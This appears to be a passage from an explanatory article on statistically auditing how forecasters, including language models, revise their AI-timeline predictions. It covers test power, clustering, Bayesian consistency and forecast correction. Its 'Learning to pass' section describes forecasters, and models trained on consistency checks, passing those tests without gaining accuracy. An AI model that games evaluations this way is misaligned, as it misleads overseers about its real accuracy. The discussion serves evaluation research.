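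The variance of a forecast for an AI milestone's arrival date only has to fall on average across all outcomes, including early arrival. For example, a forecaster who thinks hazard rates of 5% and 20% a year are equally likely starts with a standard deviation of 16.4 years. If a year passes without the milestone, the standard deviation correctly rises to 16.8 years.

The audit also has to track each forecaster's revisions individually. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters gives each anonymous respondent an identifier, so researchers can trace one person's revisions without knowing who that person is. Auditors should record whether people could see their last answer or the group's average, since either can anchor the next answer. For language models, auditors should save the exact model version and prompt, and collect several answers in fresh contexts to measure noise.

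Auditors should choose their tests and time intervals before they see the data. Augenblick and Rabin point out that an autocorrelation test requires choosing how long a period is and how soon a reversal should come. Someone who tries five tests at four intervals has 20 chances of a false alarm. If those 20 tests were independent and each used a 5% threshold, a perfectly efficient forecaster would fail at least one 64% of the time. Auditors should therefore name one main test, such as the regression of each quarterly change in probability on the previous one, and correct the other results for the number of tests. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's method, which requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

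It also helps to run the tests on a simulated forecaster that is rational by construction, as Akke and colleagues did. Without a correction for noise, their movement test gave an excess movement of 0.024 per step, although the true value was zero. Claude Opus 4.8 first noticed the problem while searching for bugs, but its proposed fix did not fully remove the bias.

As questions resolve, the auditors add each outcome to its series and check whether earlier revisions predicted the final errors. They should include every question on the original list, whether it resolved early, late or not at all.

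### How many revisions are enough

Let $\phi$ be the true autocorrelation of revisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, an audit needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\phi}\right)^2$$

independent revisions, each paired with the one before it. That is 196 for an autocorrelation of 0.2 and 784 for 0.1. One person who updates one forecast every quarter would need 49 years to provide the first number and 196 years to provide the second.

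Smaller audits also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 50 revisions, an estimate has to exceed about 0.28 to be significantly positive. If the true value is 0.2, the audit will detect it only about 29% of the time, and every significantly positive estimate will be too high.

Adding forecasters is less helpful than it seems, because people who revise on the same day have usually seen the same AI news. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard adjustment for correlated observations. If $m$ forecasters revise on each date, $n$ revisions are worth only

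$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the autocorrelation test, $\rho$ is roughly the square of the correlation between two forecasters' revisions. However many forecasters take part, the effective number can never exceed the number of dates divided by $\rho$. This sets a minimum number of dates:

| Correlation between two forecasters' revisions | Dates needed to detect 0.2 | Dates needed to detect 0.1 |
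|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 196 |
| 0.7 | 96 | 384 |
| 0.9 | 159 | 635 |

These minimums assume an unlimited supply of forecasters. With a correlation of 0.3, an audit with 20 dates needs 76 forecasters to detect an autocorrelation of 0.2, but one with 40 dates needs only eight. The same calculation applies to one forecaster who answers many questions that all depend on AI progress.

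The standard errors should also account for the news shared by revisions made on the same date. The usual method is to draw dates at random with replacement, keeping all the revisions from each date together, then recalculate the slope and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the slopes shows how uncertain the estimate is. If people take months to react to a new model, neighbouring dates share news as well, and the auditor should resample longer blocks. Final errors should be grouped in a similar way, so if one model release settles five questions, their errors belong in one group.

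This method is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time actually gives them 8% to 12% of the time. In simulations of small samples with related questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals at every sample size. A panel that has met eight times should therefore report its slope as a description and make no claims about statistical significance.

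### From a pattern to its cause

Most patterns have both innocent and less innocent explanations.

| Observed pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions continue in the same direction | Smoothing; outdated forecasts in an average; an approaching deadline | Repeat the test on individuals' forecasts, and include questions where the event happened |
| Revisions reverse | Reporting noise; overreaction | Ask the same people again within days, before any news, and see how much their answers vary |
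| Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction | Noise; overreaction; neglect of earlier evidence | Subtract the measured noise, then compare late forecasts with outcomes: too extreme after overreaction, too cautious after neglect |
| Forecasts grow more extreme | Cautious early forecasts; confirmation bias; use of log-odds | Repeat the test with plain probabilities, then check whether late forecasts are too cautious or too sure |
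| Errors have the same sign | One shared surprise; slow learning; a fixed anchor; deliberate caution | See whether the errors persist in later, non-overlapping rounds, and whether they grow with distance from a suspected anchor |
| No pattern | Efficient revisions; too little data; errors that cancel; forecasts that barely change | Report the confidence interval, test responses to weak and strong news separately, and score the forecasts |

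Deliberate caution can also make revisions predictable. Clements considered forecasters who mind errors in one direction more than the other. Suppose a government adviser thinks warning too late is worse than warning too early, and always reports a date half a standard deviation before the expected one. If the standard deviation falls from ten years to four, the reported date moves three years later even if the expected date hasn't changed. Asking for the full distribution would reveal the caution, provided the forecaster reports the distribution honestly.

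### What passing shows

Nordhaus joked that a baboon with a random-number generator could produce weakly efficient but useless forecasts, as Clements and colleagues recall. To pass the efficiency test, the baboon would have to add a random step to its previous forecast each time. If it drew a fresh number instead, its revisions would have an autocorrelation of −0.5 and it would fail. A forecast that never changes would pass even more easily. Comparing the baboon's forecasts with outcomes would still show that its revisions are useless, because the slope of its final errors on its latest revisions would be −1, which means that the best correction is to undo each revision completely.

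A forecaster can also pass the audit with a badly wrong starting belief. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of many events that really have a 30% chance, then updates correctly on one signal that is right two times out of three. A favourable signal raises the 2% to 3.9%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 1%. The average revision should be zero but is +0.27 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would take about 220 independent questions. Checking outcomes would take far fewer. About three of ten such events would happen, and two or more would be enough to reject the 2%.

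Failing a test doesn't prove that someone broke Bayes' rule either. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, gives the example of a large group of people who all start at 50%. A quarter of them move to 80% and the rest become certain, so the average jumps to 95%. This looks like an obvious violation of the martingale property, but every one of them may have updated correctly if they had expected the following:

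| News | Chance they gave it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 31.25% | 80% |
| Conclusive | 25% | 100% |
| Rules the event out | 43.75% | 0% |

These beliefs average exactly 50%. The bad news was never going to come, so an observer sees only rises.

Molavi proves that this example is typical. If there are finitely many possibilities and people initially give each a nonzero probability, any later beliefs are consistent with Bayes' rule under some view of what news was likely. With a yes-or-no question, only someone who had been completely certain and then changed their mind would clearly break the rule. The martingale property follows only if people also have correct beliefs about how likely each kind of news is. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that this property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but the theorem supports that only when those beliefs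 are correct.

Shmaya and Yariv take a middle position. They allow people to misjudge how likely each kind of news is, but not to expect news that can't occur. The starting belief must then lie between the later ones, which rules out Molavi's example but still allows almost any mixture of rises and falls.

Predictable revisions therefore show that somebody who knew the pattern could have improved on the forecasts, whatever the forecaster's reasoning. To learn about the reasoning, auditors can ask the forecaster questions before news arrives. Before a major model release, for example, they could ask how likely the model is to pass a particular test, and what the forecaster would believe if it passed and if it failed. If the forecaster gives discouraging news a 44% chance before release after release, and it never arrives, the auditors will have found the mistaken belief. They can also check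 whether the forecaster's later answers match what the forecaster said they would believe. According to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), this kind of consistency check is enough to determine whether updating that looks non-Bayesian could be Bayesian updating with wrong beliefs about the signals.

### Learning to pass

A forecaster who knows the tests can pass them without becoming more accurate. For example, someone who smooths their forecasts could hide the smoothing by adding random errors, which would make the forecasts worse on average.

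People can game some tests based on outcomes too. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes how someone who knows nothing about a process can produce forecasts that pass a calibration test whatever happens. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), an expert who knows the truth may gain more from untruthful forecasts that also pass.

Testing several forecasters on the same events makes this harder. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, which checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 70% for every event, while another says 90% for half of the events and 50% for the rest. If 90% of the events in the first group happen and 50% in the second, each forecaster is calibrated when tested alone. Testing them together shows that only the second forecaster could tell the two groups apart.

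Language models may learn to pass the tests because developers train them on those tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight models by asking them logically related questions. One of the ten checks was for the rule that Yudkowsky calls Conservation of Expected Evidence. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks.

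Paleka and colleagues then built a system that adjusted a model's answers until they agreed with each other. The adjusted answers did better on the checks the system targeted but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. A likely explanation is that knowledge of the world makes forecasters both consistent and accurate, and adjusting bad answers until they agree doesn't add any knowledge.

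He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, and sensibly propose counting the training as a success only if the Brier score also falls. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models towards the martingale property and report better calibration and no loss of accuracy once the models' beliefs had stabilised. Developers who train on one revision test should keep other tests out of training and score the model on questions that resolve afterwards.

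### When to correct a forecast

Once an audit finds a pattern, it is tempting to correct the next forecast for it. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether such corrections would have helped economists at the time. For each quarter, they estimated the link between revisions and errors using only data that were already available, corrected the new forecast, and compared its error with that of the original. They used the first 40 quarters only for estimation. These are some results for average forecasts made three quarters ahead:

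| Forecast | Change in mean squared error after correction |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | +25% |
| Real GDP growth | +12% |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +2% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | −1.5% |
| Industrial production | −3.5% |
| US federal funds rate | −20% |

The correction improved only three of the 12 macroeconomic forecasts, even though the regression behind it is some of the best-known evidence that forecasters underreact. Eva and Winkler think the biases change over time. When the pandemic began, forecasters cut their growth forecasts and the correction cut them further, but the economy recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

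Interest rates were an exception. Forecasters had underestimated the decline in rates for decades, so pushing their forecasts further in the direction of the latest revision usually helped. This correction could make forecasts worse once the trend ends.

Even when revisions are predictable, correcting for them may not improve the forecasts. For inflation measured by the GDP deflator, Nordhaus's regression reduced the squared error in predicting the next revision by about 7%, compared with assuming no revision. But correcting the forecasts for their latest revision made them less accurate.

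An estimated correction has its own error, so even if the pattern never changes, using an estimated slope helps on average only when the true slope is larger than the estimate's standard error. For an autocorrelation of 0.2, it takes 25 independent revisions to break even when predicting the next one. Outcomes are harder to predict because they also depend on later news. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that if the pattern is stable, testing on later data has less power than using the whole sample, but they doubt that forecasters can usually be confident that it is.

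A measured pattern justifies adjusting a forecast if the auditors estimated the correction on earlier data, settled on it before seeing later outcomes, and found that it improved scores on the later questions. The improvement should come from several separate periods, since one large surprise can make a bad rule look good. In Eva and Winkler's study, most of the improvement in consumer price forecasts came from 2021 and 2022, and the correction would have made the forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020.

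AI timeline forecasts are far from meeting this standard. Eva and Winkler required at least 80 quarters of data, or 20 years, while LEAP's three years of monthly surveys would provide at most 36 dates even if every survey repeated the same question. Language models can produce enough revisions much sooner, using hundreds of questions that resolve after their training data end. But developers replace models often, and a correction that works for one model needs to be retested before use on the next.
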